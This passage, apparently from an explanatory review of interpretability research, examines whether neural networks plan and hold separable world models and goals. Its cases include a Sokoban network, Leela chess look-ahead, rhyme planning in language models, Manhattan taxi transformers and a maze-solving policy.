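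However, a cart that had memorised the routine "fetch the key, then unlock the door" could also pass without comparing any options. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter definition, under which an agent has to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and let them influence its actions. Evaluation is the hardest of these to establish.

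### A network that pushes boxes

Bush and colleagues studied Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a small warehouse. In the version they used, the player has to push four boxes onto four targets on an eight-by-eight grid, where some of the squares are walls. The player can't pull a box, so one pushed into a corner stays there, and one careless move can make the puzzle unsolvable.

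In 2019 Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced a model-free network that is very good at Sokoban. It has three layers, and each layer's memory has the same layout as the board, with 32 numbers for each square. The network runs through all three layers three times before each move and carries its memory from one move to the next. It solves more levels when given extra time before its first move, which suggests planning, though the extra time could be helping in some other way.

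To find out, Bush and colleagues trained linear probes to predict, for every square, the direction from which the player will next step onto it and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Each prediction has five possible answers, the four directions and "never". The researchers had to let the network finish each level to get the correct answers, because they depend on what the network goes on to do.

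The probes did far better with the network's activations than with only a picture of the board. They could predict the answers to the questions about a square from just the 32 activations there, and adding the neighbouring squares' activations hardly helped. The network therefore seems to store each part of its plan at the square where it will carry out that part.

The answers, drawn as arrows on the board, usually form connected routes from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues watched these routes develop during the network's computation. Some grew forwards from a box and others backwards from a target, and several often grew at once. In one level, the network started with a short route that turned out to be blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. In another, it changed which target it would push a box to. These are selected examples, and the researchers describe them as qualitative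 evidence.

The researchers also made the network stand still for the first five steps of each of 1,000 levels, which gave it 15 extra passes through its layers. With each pass, the arrows predicted more accurately what it would eventually do.

The interventions used levels designed with a short route and a long one. The network normally took the short route. The researchers changed its activations to mark the squares on the short route as "never", and added an arrow pointing into the long route. They counted an intervention as successful if the network then solved the level by the long route.

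| Layer changed | Player takes the long route | With random changes instead | Box takes the long route | With random changes instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The stored routes clearly influence what the network does. The researchers supplied only the first arrow of the long route, and in their examples the probes showed that the network filled in the rest. This is good evidence for the first condition and fairly good evidence for the second, although the added arrow also pushed the network directly towards the new route.

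Bush and colleagues also tested copies of the network saved during training. The copies from which probes could read the routes well were the ones that solved more levels when they had extra time.

### Does it compare routes or only extend them?

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, studied the weights of another network with the same design to see how it builds its routes. Each of the 32 numbers belongs to a *channel* that covers the whole board, so three layers have 96 channels. The researchers inspected them all and, without probes, identified 59 that hold routes. One, for example, is active on squares from which a box will move down.

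Erasing what these 59 channels had carried over from the previous step lowered the network's success rate by 57.6 per cent. Erasing the other 37 lowered it by 10.5 per cent, and erasing a random 37 of the route channels lowered it by 41.3 per cent.

The network builds a route in four stages, which overlap in time:

1. It marks a few squares next to the boxes and targets.
2. Its weights extend these marks a square at a time, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. They extend a route more strongly in a straight line than around a corner.
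3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values. The same weights spread these back along a route and erase it.
4. If a box could leave its square in two directions, the two routes suppress each other until only the stronger is left.

The weights in the second stage encode where a push moves a box. This knowledge of an action's effects is part of a world model, and most of the Othello experiments didn't test for it. The network learned it through model-free training.

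The third stage is a simple kind of evaluation. In one level, a route growing backwards from a target ran into a wall. Negative values spread back to an earlier junction, and a different branch replaced the blocked one and reached the box. When Taufeeque and colleagues forced the values near the wall to be positive, the network kept the blocked route and planned to push the box through the wall. So a predicted consequence determines whether the network keeps a route.

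The network doesn't seem to measure how good the surviving routes are, though. In training, it lost 0.1 points for every move, so short routes were worth more than long ones. Yet the activations along a route don't reflect its length. The network usually takes short routes because they are complete sooner.

Suppose one route is four squares long, another is seven, and each grows by one square from both ends on every pass. The short route is complete after two passes and the long one after four. But if five squares of the long route are already in place, it needs only one more pass and is completed first. Taufeeque and colleagues used this weakness to make their network choose the longer of two routes. When two routes were equally good, a slight bias in the weights determined which one the network chose.

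The driver with the map could find the shortest route without adding up distances, by extending every route outwards at the same time and taking the first one completed. This network also makes no measurements, but it discards paths that fail and usually settles on a short one, so it does more than extend paths. However, it has nothing like the estimated values that MuZero's built-in search compares.

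Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the activations resemble a value function and the network is a real example of a *mesa-optimizer*, a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning. The evidence for an internal search is strong, but the claim about values is weaker because the activations do not encode route length, the most common difference between two routes that both work.

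They understood the weights well enough to help the network solve a level of 40 by 40 squares, by strengthening the route-extending weights by a factor of 1.4. The network had trained only on boards of 10 by 10, including the outer walls. They found the same mechanisms in four more separately trained networks. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a simplified Pac-Man game and in a network of a different design. Still, Sokoban suits this kind of planning unusually well, because each move affects only neighbouring squares and the network's memory has the same shape as the board.

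### Look-ahead in chess

Chess is harder to plan on a grid because a single move can change what pieces across the board can do. Jenner and colleagues studied Leela Chess Zero's network without the search that normally accompanies it. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, describes the network as a transformer with 15 layers and about 109 million parameters that handles each of the 64 squares much as a language model handles a token.

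Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles that have one clearly best line of play and are hard to solve without looking ahead. Here, move 1 is the player's first move, move 2 is the opponent's reply and move 3 is the player's next move. The researchers found three signs that the network represents move 3 when choosing move 1.

The first evidence came from *activation patching*, which means copying activations from one run of a network into another. The researchers altered a piece so that the best move changed, then copied the activations from the altered position into the original one, one square at a time. Patching the square where move 3 would end had an unusually large effect on the network's choice of move 1.

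They then found that one attention head, a unit that copies information between positions, carries information from the square where move 3 ends to the square where move 1 ends. Cutting that one connection made the network much less likely to choose the right first move. The third sign was that a probe could predict the best move two turns ahead with 92 per cent accuracy.

In these puzzles, a future move helps determine the present one, as Hanna and Ameisen's second condition requires. Their first condition fits chess less well, because the version of the network that Jenner and colleagues used takes only the current position as input. When it reaches move 3, it starts again without access to its earlier representation of that move.

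All three tests also follow the winning line, so they don't show whether the network works out what would happen after other first moves and rejects them. Because Jenner and colleagues used only puzzles that the network solves, their results show that it can look ahead but not how often its choice of move depends on looking ahead.

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found many positions where the network looks ahead but then plays a different move. They read a move from each layer by passing that layer's activations directly to the part of the network that normally produces the final output. In some puzzles, a middle layer gave the right move but the final output was wrong. They call these "forgotten puzzles" and collected 8,648 of them, compared with 23,601 solved puzzles that met the same criteria.

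The look-ahead works much as usual in forgotten puzzles. The square where move 3 ends still has an outsized effect, and a probe can still predict the move up to 79 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent for solved puzzles. In one position, cutting the single connection from move 3 to move 1 reduced the probability of the right move from 5.8 to 1.0 per cent.

The last layers seem to override the result with a general preference for safe play. In 87.3 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, the solution involves a sacrifice, and the network usually plays a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues changed the activations in a late layer so that the network put less weight on reducing the opponent's threats. It then solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the change raised its success rate from 88.6 to 92.4 per cent, but the network also failed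 some puzzles it had solved before.

The network also has an output that estimates the chance of winning from a position. Sandmann and colleagues used it to compare the position after the correct move with the position after the move the network chose. In 97 per cent of forgotten puzzles, the estimate was higher after the correct move. A planner that tried both moves and compared the estimates would therefore nearly always have chosen the correct one. The network's weights contained the information needed for this comparison, but the network didn't use it when choosing a move in a single pass.

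### Rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Language models choose words instead of moves, and looking ahead helps them rhyme. In the best-known experiment, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) recounts how they gave the model the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

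Lindsey and colleagues broke the model's activations down into *features*, each of which tends to respond to one idea. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the second line became "His hunger was a powerful habit". They could also make the model end the line with an unrelated word, such as "green", by adding a feature for that word.

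The first intervention meets both conditions because the middle of the line changed to suit the new ending. "Like a starving" prepares for an animal, and "a powerful" prepares for a habit. The experiment doesn't show what, if anything, the model compares, though the presence of two candidates might suggest that it compares them. As Maar and colleagues point out, the evidence is a few examples from one model, and outsiders can't repeat the experiment because the model isn't public.

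### Choosing "an" before "accountant"

Hanna and Ameisen looked for the same ability in Qwen-3, a family of open models in several sizes. In their simplest test, a model completes sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The answer is "an accountant", but the model has to write "a" or "an" before it writes the noun.

All five models were good at choosing "a" where it was correct. Only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, reliably chose "an", getting more than 80 per cent of those cases right. The models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters always chose "a", while those with 4 and 8 billion fell in between. In a similar test with "is" and "are", some of the smaller models could do the arithmetic but still wrote phrases like "there are 1 dog", so not knowing the answer doesn't fully explain their errors.

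In the 14-billion-parameter model, features for "accountant" are active before the model writes the article, and they activate other features that promote "an". When Hanna and Ameisen set such features to zero in cases that a model got right, "an" became less likely. When they multiplied the features by five in cases that a model got wrong, "an" became much more likely. Strengthening random features didn't help. Removing or strengthening the relevant features had little effect where "a" was correct, presumably because a model writes "a" by default.

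One objection is that "accountant" might promote "an" directly, because the two words often appear together. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen strengthened the "accountant" features while holding the other features fixed. The effect was much weaker, so "accountant" seems to promote "an" partly through the features that promote articles. Another objection is that the model may treat "an accountant" as one long word, which would leave nothing to plan. Hanna and Ameisen reply that models also plan when they write "there is 1 dog left", where that explanation is much less plausible.

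This is planning in their sense, but over a very short distance. The noun affects only the choice between two options for the word just before it.

### Couplets in open models

The Qwen-3 models did much less planning when they completed couplets. The 14-billion-parameter model found a proper rhyme about 60 per cent of the time, but it usually showed little sign of preparing the rhyme when it began the second line. Features that activate near the end of a line of poetry caused it to copy the rhyme sound from the end of the first line, and it then picked a word to match.

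At the end of the first line, Hanna and Ameisen suppressed its rhyme and strengthened another. The larger models then ended the second line with the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time. The intervention also changed the words in the middle of the second line, but the new words didn't make the new rhyme more likely. With the intervention still in place, the models were just as likely to finish the original line with the new rhyme. The models therefore met the first condition in a fair share of cases but mostly failed the second.

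Hanna and Ameisen found some signs of planning over a few words. The 14-billion-parameter model sometimes had a feature for "night" before it wrote "in the night". When they added features of this kind to models continuing children's stories, the models occasionally built a whole phrase around the new word, and larger models did so more often.

Maar and colleagues came to a much more positive conclusion, arguing that even the smallest of the 23 open models they tested, which had 1 to 32 billion parameters, plan ahead. By changing activations at the end of a couplet's first line, they could consistently change the rhyme of the second. The words leading up to the rhyme also changed. For example, one model originally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". After an intervention towards words that rhyme with "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

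They also tested whether models choose the words in the middle of a line to set up its ending. They took second lines that the models had written, removed the last word, and asked the models to fill it in without showing them the first line. Every model chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance would predict. Some of this might be due to subject matter. A first line that ends in "fright" is probably about fear, and a second line on the same subject could easily end in "night" without any planning.

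The location of the intervention also matters. Any model that rhymes depends on the last word of the first line, because that word sets the rhyme. Changing the activations at that word is much like changing the word in the poem. A model that selected a rhyme only at the end of the second line, without planning it, would also respond to the change.

### Using the rhyme at the line break

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) separated the two possibilities by testing the last word of the first line and the line break after it. The line break has no sound of its own, so a rhyme stored there must have been copied there. They tested models with up to 70 billion parameters from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families.

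In the largest model of each family, a probe at the line break predicted the coming rhyme much better than a probe at the first word of the second line. The difference tended to grow with model size. In ordinary text, probes for the word eight tokens ahead did no better than a guess based on how common each word is.

Then they used activation patching to find out whether the models use this information. They took activations from a couplet with a different rhyme and copied them into the original run. The table shows how often the model switched to the new rhyme when they did this in all layers at once:

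| Largest model in the family | Patching the last word | Patching the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma-3-27B makes much use of the copy at the line break. The probes found the information there in the other two models as well, but those models continue to rely on the original word. So do all the smaller models that Ma and Rui tested, including the smaller versions of Gemma-3. This is a clear case of a probe finding information that a network doesn't use.

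In Gemma-3-27B, patching the last word redirects the rhyme until around layer 30. After that, patching the last word has much less effect and patching the line break has more. In the best single layer, patching the line break redirected the rhyme 63 per cent of the time. Ma and Rui traced the copying to five attention heads. Changing only what those heads carried from the last word to the line break redirected the rhyme 57 per cent of the time, about 90 per cent as often as patching the line break did.

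These figures come from only five pairs of couplets, and the success rate for the best layer ranged from 40 to 90 per cent across pairs. Ma and Rui also acknowledge that a representation might affect the output only because they had inserted it artificially. More fundamentally, they measured only the rhyme, so their test addresses the first condition but doesn't show whether Gemma-3-27B chooses the words in the middle of the line to lead up to the rhyme.

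It is also unclear why this one model is different. Size can't be the whole explanation, because Llama-3.1-70B is more than twice as large. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that teacher forcing does little to train models to plan backwards, because a model that fails to predict "an" receives the correct word anyway. Reinforcement learning might encourage more planning, because a model then has to continue from its own mistakes.

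### When the criteria are too easy to meet

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) uses a slightly different test. A feature counts as part of a plan if it promotes a future word, and if suppressing it changes the next word, changes at least one word on the way, and removes the future word from the text. The test doesn't measure whether the words on the way suited the future word.

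Given the carrot couplet, Gemma-2-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters, wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". None of its features passed the test. Features for "habit" affected the output only when the model was about to write that word, so the model seems not to have planned it in advance.

Nainani and colleagues also tested the model on 60 short programming tasks that it could solve. They found planning in 13, improvisation in 11, and no clear answer in the rest. In one task, the model had to sort a list by the second item in each entry, which requires a "1" near the end of the line. Suppressing features for "1" several words earlier made the model close the bracket too soon, and the program failed.

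Another of their examples shows how this kind of test can mislead. The task was to find the *n*th tetrahedral number, and the correct formula contains the factor (*n* + 2). Suppressing a feature that promotes "2" made the model abandon the formula, so Nainani and colleagues count the feature as planning. But they trace it back to the word "find" in the instructions. The model reads from left to right, so at that point it hasn't reached any mention of what it has to find, and the feature can't be a plan for the formula. Suppressing it may have removed the "2" only by disrupting the model. An intervention is more convincing if it produces a different but sensible plan, as in the couplet about the rabbit.

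### From a future target to a search

Some of these networks do little more than represent a target, while others also adjust their earlier steps to reach it. There is much less evidence of networks comparing the consequences of several options.

| Network | Does the represented future cause later output? | Does it shape earlier steps? | Does the network compare consequences? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban network | Yes | Yes | It drops blocked routes, and the first complete route usually wins |
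| Leela, without search | It starts again at each move | Yes, in selected puzzles | The tests follow only the winning line |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, couplets | Yes, in a few examples | Yes, in a few examples | Two candidates were active, but no test of comparison |
| Qwen-3 14B, "a" or "an" | Yes | Yes, by one word | No evidence |
| Qwen-3 14B, couplets | Sometimes | Rarely | No evidence |
| Gemma-3-27B, couplets | Yes | Not measured | Not measured |

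The Sokoban network shows the most planning, but it is also much smaller than the others and plays a game with very simple rules, which makes its plans easier to find. The language experiments covered simple tasks and mostly open models with at most 70 billion parameters, so they don't rule out that larger models can search among consequences.

A direct test would change the predicted consequence of an option without changing the options. Suppose the cart could fetch a key from room 1 or room 4 and was about to choose room 4. An experimenter could change its activations to encode a locked door on the way to room 4. The cart should then go to room 1 if it compares consequences, but still set off for room 4 if it is following a routine. Forcing the Sokoban network to ignore a wall was close to this experiment. In a couplet, the equivalent would be to change how well "rabbit" fits the rest of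 the poem, without suppressing "rabbit" itself, and see whether the model switches to "habit".

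## Testing whether the two can be changed independently

A network can compare the consequences of its options and still be useless for any goal but its own. The Sokoban network's weights encode where a push moves a box, for example, but the experiments on it changed its routes and not its goal. They don't show whether it could use the same knowledge to push every box away from the targets. To find out whether prediction and steering are separable in a network, researchers have to make two changes to it, one at a time:

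1. In a goal swap, they change the goal. The network should pursue the new one, and its forecasts of what each action does should stay the same.
2. In a world swap, they change where the network places itself, or one fact about its environment. Its forecasts should change to match, and it should go on pursuing the same goal.

Suppose the cart is in room 2 and the charger is in room 3, so the cart is about to press right. Changing its goal to room 1 should make it press left. Leaving the goal alone and changing its record of its own position to room 4 should also make it press left. But the cart should predict that pressing left leads to room 1 in the first case and room 3 in the second, so the test has to check forecasts as well as actions.

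Some world swaps are much easier to pass than others. If someone convinces the driver with the table of turns that she is at a different junction, she looks up a different entry and still heads for the same place. She can switch to a new destination just as easily. But she can't route around a closed street until someone corrects her table. Changing a position therefore tests whether a network keeps its position separate from its goal, while changing a fact about the streets tests whether it can plan with that fact.

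The way a network fails suggests what is wrong:

| Swap | What happens | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The actions stay the same | The edit missed the goal, or the network is following habits |
| Goal | The actions change, but the forecasts get worse | The goal and the world model share activations |
| World | Neither forecasts nor actions change | The network doesn't use that information, or has another copy |
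| World | The actions suit the new position but no longer lead to the goal | The network stores the goal relative to its position |
| World | The actions change next to the altered street but not further away | The network has memorised turns and doesn't plan routes |

A large enough edit can disrupt any network, so each swap also needs a comparison with a random edit of the same size.

### Manhattan from the outside

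Researchers seem to have come closest to making both swaps in transformers trained on taxi rides. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) represented Manhattan as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 street segments. Each ride consisted of an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions, and the transformers learned to predict the next direction. One transformer learned from shortest routes, another from routes that were shortest after random changes to the length of each street (a rough substitute for traffic), and a third from random walks.

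All three networks did very well on the usual checks. Their top-ranked turn was legal almost every time, and 96 to 99 per cent of their routes between new pairs of endpoints were valid. The network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route 97 per cent of the time.

Legal turns are weak evidence of a world model, though. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until all are full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that ignores the board and picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions. They therefore compared longer sequences. Their *compression* test, on which a perfect network scores 1, measures whether a network accepts the same continuations after any two routes that have reached the same intersection and have the same destination.

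They also introduced detours. The account of this experiment quoted earlier described blocked streets, but strictly speaking nobody blocked any. At each turn, with a fixed probability, the researchers replaced the network's choice with another legal turn, and they always left a possible route to the destination. These are the results with randomly chosen detours:

| Rides in training | Probe finds the current intersection | Compression score | Valid routes without detours | With 1% of turns replaced | With 75% replaced |
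|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 91% | 0.10 | 99% | 69% | 0% |
| Shortest routes with traffic | 92% | 0.05 | 96% | 52% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 0.50 | 99% | 99% | 74% |

Finally, Vafa and colleagues tried to draw the street map that the routes implied. They kept the real intersections and added a false street only when a route couldn't be explained without one. Even for the random-walk network, the map contained streets that ran in impossible directions and would have needed flyovers. A map drawn from correct routes, with errors added at the same rate as the network's, looked much more like Manhattan. They concluded that the network was far from having learned the street map.

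### Manhattan from the inside

The bad routes could result from a wrong street map or from a mistake about the current location on a correct one. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the activations of the random-walk network to tell these explanations apart.

Averaging the activations over many visits to an intersection and subtracting the average for all intersections gave one direction in the activations per intersection. In the best layer, the direction that most closely matched the current activations was the right one at least 90 per cent of the time for 99.6 per cent of intersections.

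Unlike Othello-GPT, the network also keeps a running record of its position. When the researchers erased the position information from earlier points in rides of about 30 moves, their accuracy at reading the current intersection fell from 99.8 to 14.8 per cent. When they left the last six positions in place, it was 91.7 per cent.

For a world swap, the researchers chose two intersections from which the taxi could reach the same destination in one move, but by different turns. When the taxi reached the first, they subtracted that intersection's direction from the activations and added the direction for the second. In 93 per cent of 200 cases, the network then chose the turn that would reach the destination from the second intersection. It never did so without the edit, and did so in 8 per cent of cases when they used random intersections. For 94 per cent of the 4,202 intersections they could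 test, the edit worked more than half the time.

The destination stayed the same, so the network passes the easier kind of world swap. But the test covers only one move, right next to the goal, and the driver with the table would pass it too.

The network also represents where streets lead. Beckmann and colleagues inserted an intersection's direction into otherwise averaged activations, gave the network a legal turn, and recorded which of 4,516 candidate intersections had the direction that grew most. This was the correct next intersection for 76.6 per cent of 8,934 streets. Probes could also identify the intersection that each possible turn would reach, including turns the taxi didn't take. Their accuracy was 89.2 per cent at intersections left out of their training.

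The first test is probably the stronger evidence, because the network itself has to work out the next intersection. A probe might learn a general rule such as "north means a little further up", since the activations also encode latitude and longitude. The harder world swap would have required removing a street from the activations and checking whether the taxi drove around the gap, which neither test did.

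### The goal compass

Changing the taxi's destination in the prompt is easy, but changing it inside the network requires finding the activations that guide the taxi there. Beckmann and colleagues found a signal, which they call the *goal compass*, that represents the bearing from the taxi to its destination and makes turns in that direction more likely.

When they set the compass to a chosen bearing before every move, the taxi travelled that way for up to 12 moves, with a median error of 18 degrees. They allowed only legal turns in this experiment, so it can't show whether the network's knowledge of the streets survived the change. Removing the compass gives better evidence, because the network could then choose any turn:

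| Shortest distance to the destination | Reaches it normally | Without the compass | With a random signal removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–6 moves | 100% | 68% | 100% |
| 7–11 moves | 100% | 54% | 100% |
| 12–17 moves | 99% | 38% | 98% |
| 18–32 moves | 94% | 23% | 94% |

Without the compass, at least 99.5 per cent of the taxi's moves were still legal, meaning they followed real streets, but it mostly failed to reach distant destinations. Some of the successes may be luck, because a ride counted as a success if the taxi passed through its destination at any point in 128 moves.

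Another signal controls how directly the taxi drives. The network learned only from random walks, and its routes were on average 3.72 times as long as the shortest ones. Changing a single direction in its activations reduced this to 1.26 times, but the share of rides that ended at the destination also fell, from 94.7 to 88.6 per cent. Some of the network's steering can therefore be changed without retraining.

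### How a good street map produced bad routes

The network represents thousands of intersections in a fairly small space. Ninety per cent of the variation among the 4,516 directions lies in 244 dimensions, so they can't all be at right angles to one another. On average, each direction is only 48 degrees from its nearest neighbour. Researchers call this kind of overlapping storage *superposition*.

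Suppose the signal for the taxi's real intersection has a strength of 360. The direction for another intersection, 48 degrees away, then also has a reading of 360 × cos 48°, or about 241, although the taxi isn't there. Other activity has to add more than 119 to that reading before the wrong intersection has the higher one. If the real signal falls to 171, adding more than 57 is enough.

Most of these mix-ups are harmless because intersections with the same set of legal turns tend to have similar directions. A turn that is legal at the wrong intersection is therefore usually legal at the right one, and the record of recent positions lets the network recover. In tests with the inductive-bias probe, the Othello networks also tended to group states that permit the same next moves. This looked like a defect there, but in the taxi network it limits the damage from a mistake.

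The serious errors occur when the signal for the real intersection is very weak. This happens mainly when a taxi has already made at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 from its destination. Such positions make up only 0.1 per cent of those in ordinary rides, because the endpoints in training were usually close together. In the rides used to produce the odd street map, they made up 5.4 per cent of positions and accounted for 57 per cent of the departures from real streets.

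In about a quarter of the illegal moves, the strongest signal was for a wrong intersection with somewhat similar activations but few of the same legal turns. In another quarter, the right intersection still had the strongest signal, but weaker signals for wrong intersections promoted an illegal turn. In 29 per cent, the position information had degraded so far that the strongest wrong intersection had almost nothing in common with the right one. Most of the rest occurred late in rides, when a signal that promotes stopping was also active.

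To check this explanation, Beckmann and colleagues added the correct intersection's direction to the activations after every move:

| Test | Before | After | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rides that stay on real streets | 91.5% | 97.3% | 68% |
| Rides completed despite detours | 63.1% | 71.9% | 24% |
| Compression score | 0.524 | 0.691 | 35% |

The repair requires the researchers to supply the network's location, so it doesn't make the network reliable without their help. But it shows that the network can drive much better without learning anything new about the streets. Most of the illegal rides happened because the network lost track of its location, but the repair fixed only about a quarter of the failed detours. In the detour tests, the researchers replaced three-quarters of the taxi's turns with the legal turn the network rated least likely, and some rides failed because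 the network stopped in the wrong place.

The low compression score is also poor evidence that the model's street map is wrong. In all 146 pairs of routes that Beckmann and colleagues inspected, the activations identified the shared intersection correctly after both routes, including in the 94 pairs that failed. The errors came later in the ride. When they kept the same 12-move routes and only moved the destination further away, the score fell from 0.983 to 0.167.

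Vafa and colleagues were still right that the network is fragile. Whether it has the wrong streets or has lost track of its position makes little difference to someone relying on its directions, but it matters to someone trying to correct the network.

### How far the independence goes

The compass gives the direction of the destination but doesn't search for a route, as a planner would. Suppose a driver in the nine-junction town is going from D to F, and the street between E and F is closed. The compass takes her to E, where F is straight ahead but unreachable. If she turns up to B, F lies diagonally down and to the right, so going on to C and going back to E look equally good. A planner would choose C because the street from E to F is closed. Manhattan's streets are regular enough for a compass and a knowledge of legal turns to work most of the time, and none of the results shows the network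 comparing routes.

The taxi's compass also combines the goal with the position, as the cart network did by storing the difference between its own room and the charger's. Setting the compass north is therefore less than a full goal swap, although it makes the taxi drive north while the prompt still names a destination in the south.

Changing the destination can also change the strength of the network's signal for the taxi's current position. Beckmann and colleagues took 800 partial rides and replaced only the destination, choosing one that was either 1 to 5 moves away or 30 to 69 moves away. The signal was weaker with the distant destination in about 87 per cent of cases. The median drop was 59, and the signal's strength is often around 400. They suspect that the network learned this adjustment but don't know what it is for. A distant destination also makes the moves already taken less likely,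 so distance may not be the only cause.

On short routes, this weakening does little immediate harm. When the researchers changed the destination after the fixed 12-move routes, the activations still identified the right intersection in 419 of 420 cases. But illegal moves in the rest of the ride rose from 0.06 per thousand when the new destination was 1–4 moves away to 9.18 per thousand when it was 61–99 moves away. The longer rides explain part of that increase, but the network's representation of its position depends to some extent on its destination, so its prediction and steering are only partly independent.

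### What different rides teach

Beckmann and colleagues repeated their measurements on the other two networks and on two smaller ones trained on random walks. One of the smaller networks was also trained with next-latent prediction, which Teoh and colleagues introduced.

| Training | Intersections identified reliably | Intersections where position edits usually work | Next intersection read correctly | Error when following the compass | Detours completed |
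|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 12.7% | 14.9% | 23.5% | 25.8° | 0.0% |
| Shortest routes with traffic | 17.1% | 16.9% | 12.2% | 23.2° | 0.2% |
| Random walks, large network | 99.6% | 94.0% | 89.2% | 18.1° | 63.1% |
| Random walks, small network | 99.7% | 88.5% | 81.9% | 17.3° | 77.5% |
| Random walks, small, next-latent | 99.9% | 87.1% | 94.8% | 17.6° | 78.5% |

The networks trained on shortest routes represent the right direction of travel, but represent individual intersections and streets much less well. A network can therefore learn to head in the right direction without learning much of the street map.

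The 12.7 per cent figure should be interpreted carefully because it depends on comparing activations with a simple average for each intersection. In a separate experiment on the same network, a trained probe identified positions 92 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for the averages. But edits based on the probe redirected the next move only 20.5 per cent of the time, compared with 35.5 per cent for edits based on the averages. The network evidently contains more position information than the averages capture, but the directions best for reading that information aren't the best for changing what the network does.

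Random walks cover streets that an efficient driver would avoid, which probably helps the random-walk network more than the amount of data does. That network was trained on far more rides than the shortest-route network, but the quantity of data alone doesn't explain the difference. The large network trained on routes with traffic has the same design as the large random-walk network and processed more text in total, about 8.4 billion tokens compared with 4.7 billion. Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern in Othello, where a network trained on randomly generated games handled replaced moves almost perfectly and one trained on championship games failed immediately.

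A network that navigates better doesn't necessarily have a better internal street map. The small networks complete more detours than the large random-walk network, although position edits work less consistently in them. The small networks also lose track of their position less often, possibly because they went through the training rides six times instead of once.

Beckmann and colleagues also followed one small network through 300,000 training updates:

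| Updates | Intersections with all legal turns correct | Error in reading the compass | Intersections identified reliably | Detours completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2.5% | 77.7° | 0.4% | 0% |
| 1,500 | 86.8% | 24.6° | 8.8% | 4% |
| 10,000 | 99.4% | 19.4° | 71.1% | 29% |
| 45,000 | 99.4% | 19.1° | 97.6% | 59.5% |
| 300,000 | 98.8% | 18.3° | 99.6% | 77% |

The network learned which turns were legal and which way the destination lay long before it could reliably tell intersections apart. Knowing which turns are legal is a kind of prediction, so this doesn't show that steering came before prediction. The network learned a rough version of both skills first and precise positions later. This was a single run, so the order may not be general.

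### Goal edits in a maze

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier experiment that used only the goal swap. It studied a model-free agent rewarded for reaching a piece of cheese, which in training was always near the top-right corner of the maze. When the cheese was somewhere else, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the corner. Its choice depended partly on how close the cheese was, so the agent seemed to have at least two goals.

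About halfway through the network, the researchers found 11 channels that track the position of the cheese. They replaced the activations in those channels with ones from other mazes. When the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, the agent's most likely move changed at 40 per cent of the points where it had to choose between cheese and corner. When the cheese was in the same place, the move changed at 11 per cent, so the channels carry some other information too.

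Changing just one of the 32,768 activations at that layer often sent the agent to a new part of the maze. The edit worked better for places near the agent's usual route to the corner, and changing all 11 channels helped only slightly more. Moving the real cheese was more effective than either edit, so the network must also track the cheese in ways the researchers hadn't found.

Mini and colleagues could also weaken the pull of the cheese and strengthen the pull of the corner at the same time, without the edits interfering with each other. But they didn't measure what the agent predicts about the maze. It sees the whole maze before every move, so it could reach a new target with very little stored knowledge. Spies and colleagues made the opposite change in their maze-solving transformers, adding or removing connections while the target stayed the same. This harder kind of world swap worked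 only some of the time. Each team tested a different kind of network, so the two results together don't show that any one network passes the whole test.

### Language models that don't use what they represent

A language model can fail before any swap, because it may form a world model from its prompt and then not use it. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) placed unrelated words on a grid of 16 or 25 squares, or along a line, and showed models a long random walk from word to neighbouring word. The models' activations gradually took on the shape of the grid, with the representations of neighbouring words becoming more alike.

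In the first experiment, four open models from the Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 families had to continue the walk. They usually named a legal neighbour when the walk was already part of their own reply, but struggled when it was in the user's message and a few formatting tokens separated it from the answer. Their activations reflected the grid equally well in both cases.

The second experiment tests the goal swap through behaviour, by giving the model a new task in the same environment. After the walk, the model saw examples of a rule such as "go two squares down" and had to apply it to another word. On the small grid, the open models were right about 40 per cent of the time at best. For the rule "go one square down", picking any neighbour seen in the walk would be right 33 per cent of the time.

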